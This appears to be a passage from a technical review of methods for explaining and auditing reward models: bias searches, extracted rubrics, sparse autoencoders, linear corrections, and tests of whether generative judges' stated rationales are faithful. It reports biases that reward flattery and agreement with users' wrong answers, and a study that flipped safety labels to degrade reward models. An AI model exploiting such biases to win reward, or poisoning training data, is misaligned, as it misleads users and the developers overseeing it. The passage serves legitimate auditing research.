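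Wang and colleagues also found that a bias can depend on the topic. Turning text into a list changed the score by an average of only 0.02 points across a broad mix of prompts, but raised it by 2.30 points when users asked how to do an everyday task. A developer who checked only the overall average would have missed this bias.

The search found candidates in only seven of 20 topics. In tests with planted biases, it was most likely to suggest the right feature when a fair share of the sampled responses had it and a fair share didn't. What counts as a bias also depends partly on Claude's taste. One of the ten involved suggesting a mental health professional to users distressed by a conspiracy theory, which many people would consider good advice.

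*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) summarizes a reward model's tendencies in a written rubric, using reinforcement learning to search for one that makes an LLM judge choose as the reward model does. For a reward model trained on the preferences of ordinary chat users, judges using the best rubrics matched about 76% of its choices on new pairs. One of these rubrics included preferences for concrete results "even if minor inaccuracies" and for accepting the user's premise, which is a useful warning about flattery and false claims. But the rubric doesn't account for about a quarter of the choices, and a rubric might never include a preference as narrow as the one for goblins.

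A rubric found this way could also name a quality that only correlates with the real cause of the score. Sodhi and colleagues leave open whether editing a rubric criterion would change the behavior of a policy trained on it.

### Looking inside the model

Developers can also build a reward model whose score is easier to break down. The simplest version gives separate scores for named qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, and combines them with weights. If the weights are 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for correctness, a response that scores 4 for helpfulness and 2 for correctness gets a reward of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2. These weights are used to calculate the reward, unlike the percentages in RM-R1's written rubrics.

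But the arithmetic doesn't show why correctness scored 2. A confident tone could raise the correctness score just as it could raise a single overall score. Training also requires people to rate every quality separately, which is expensive. And developers still have to test such a model from outside. When Reber and colleagues examined ArmoRM, a model of this type, they varied how often the helpful responses in their test data were also more complex. As this overlap increased, a simple average made helpfulness seem more important, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed nearly constant.

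Sparse autoencoders look for finer detail and don't need those ratings. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active for any given text. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most and give it a label. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build one into the reward model itself, so that the score is

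$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

where *z_i* is the strength of feature *i* in the response and *w_i* is its weight. By changing the weights of a few safety features, Zhang and colleagues shifted the scores on safety data while barely changing them elsewhere.

The features' contributions add up exactly to the score, but the labels describing the features are only approximate. GPT-4o wrote the labels after reading samples, and one feature's label covers scientific calculations, programming and stories with a technical theme. In the 8-billion-parameter version, up to 192 of about 65,000 features contribute to each score, so a complete explanation is a long list of these labels.

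The same tool works on a reward model that has already been trained. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared how active each feature was in preferred and rejected responses to safety prompts. Of 16,384 features, the one with the largest difference responded to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. GPT-4o and human annotators also rated 500 random features for relevance to safety, and they agreed more than 80% of the time. This agreement is encouraging, but most random features probably have nothing to do with safety and are easy to rate. Shi and colleagues also used the features to pick training pairs and reversed the labels on those pairs. Reward models trained on the altered data became much worse at safety but not at chat. The features therefore identified influential training data, but this doesn't show that they caused a particular score.

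In *SparseRM* (2025), four of the ten most prominent features for judging truthfulness concerned whether a statement was correct, as a developer would hope. Wang and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders before settling on their search, but report that early attempts to find undesirable features this way were less fruitful.

Linear corrections don't produce an explanation in words, but they can show that a bias has a simple internal form. Fein and colleagues average the activations for texts with a feature, such as long answers, and for matching texts without it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction *p*, scaled to length 1. They then remove that direction from the activations *h* before the reward head computes the score:

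$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

This worked for length, for position in a list of answers, and for the penalty on expressions of uncertainty. In the oldest of the five reward models, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. With all three corrections, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method failed for agreement with the user. Whenever removing that direction made the models less likely to favor a user's wrong answer, it also caused another problem, such as making them less likely to favor a right one. The activations for flattery and for justified agreement seem to overlap too much for one direction to separate them.

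A developer has to name a bias before correcting it this way. *BiasReducer* relaxes this requirement slightly. It edits the reward head and chooses the corrections that suit each new dataset, but only for attributes that someone defined in advance.

Developers may also need to look beyond the preference data to the language model that a reward model was built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used word lists from psychology to compare ten open reward models, and found differences in values that came from the underlying language models. Annotators' reasons would not reveal such a bias, because it was there before the reward model was trained on their choices.

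### How these methods compare with rationales

The table compares the main methods with rationales written by a generative reward model. The last column lists the most important things each method misses.

| Method | What it explains | Checked against the score? | Cost per judgment | Access an outsider needs | What it can't find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written rationale | One verdict | No, unless someone runs a separate test | Writing the text, sometimes thousands of tokens | The stored text | Influences the model doesn't mention |
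| *RewardExplainer* | One score gap | Yes, in training; each new reason needs its own test | One short text, plus two rewrites per reason to test it | Scores for any text | Causes that a small edit can't isolate |
| Contrastive explanations | One choice | Yes | 30 rewrites | Scores for any text | Qualities outside the list |
| Double rewrites | Average effect of one quality | Yes | None; two rewrites per response in the test data | Scores for any text | Qualities nobody tests; reasons for one score |
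| Separate scores | One score | The sum is exact | Almost none | The separate scores and weights | What moved each separate score |
| Sparse autoencoder | One score or a tendency | Exact only if built into the model | Little after training and labeling | Activations | Influences with no clear label |
| Automated bias search | A tendency on one topic | Yes | None; one search per topic | Scores for any text | Features rare in the sampled responses |
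| Extracted rubric | A general tendency | Only by predicting choices | None; one long search | Scores for many pairs | Narrow or unusual preferences |
| Linear correction | One named bias | Yes, by removing it | Almost none | Activations and the ability to change them | Biases nobody named, or entangled ones |

Self-written rationales are convenient because they come with every verdict and need no extra tools. They can also point to a particular error in a particular response, which a rubric or an average effect can't do. But every method based on editing includes a check that rationales lack, and researchers have used several of these methods to find flaws in scalar models that nobody had planted.

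Scalar models are also easier to test this way. A scalar model normally gives the same text the same score every time, and an experimenter can see a change of 0.3 even when the winner stays the same. A generative reward model may output only a winner, and its verdict can vary between runs. To detect an equally small effect, an experimenter would have to repeat each judgment many times or read the probability of the verdict.

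None of these studies measured whether the explanations help people inspect a reward model. AI judges rated the quality of *RewardExplainer*'s reasons, and language models did most of the searching and filtering in the other methods. There is better evidence that these tools help developers than that rationales do, but only because the tools have led to specific, tested discoveries.

### Running the same tests on a model's own reasons

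The edit tests don't require a scalar model. An experimenter could also use them to check the reasons a generative reward model gives, as in the earlier example of the cited source. Rastogi's experiment with short profiles was similar, but its models weren't judging responses. *RewardExplainer* used only scalar models, and Wang and colleagues leave generative ones to future work.

The most informative experiment would compare a reward model's own reasons with an outsider's. Researchers would collect 300 verdicts from a generative reward model and extract three reasons from each rationale. An explainer that never saw the rationales would propose three reasons for each of the same verdicts, and the researchers would run the same edits on both sets. If, say, 60% of the model's own reasons passed and 45% of the explainer's did, the rationales would contain information about the verdicts that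 an outsider can't get from the responses alone, as Mayne and colleagues found for models explaining their answers to questions. If both sets passed equally often, a developer could use a cheaper scalar model and get reasons of similar quality from an explainer when needed.
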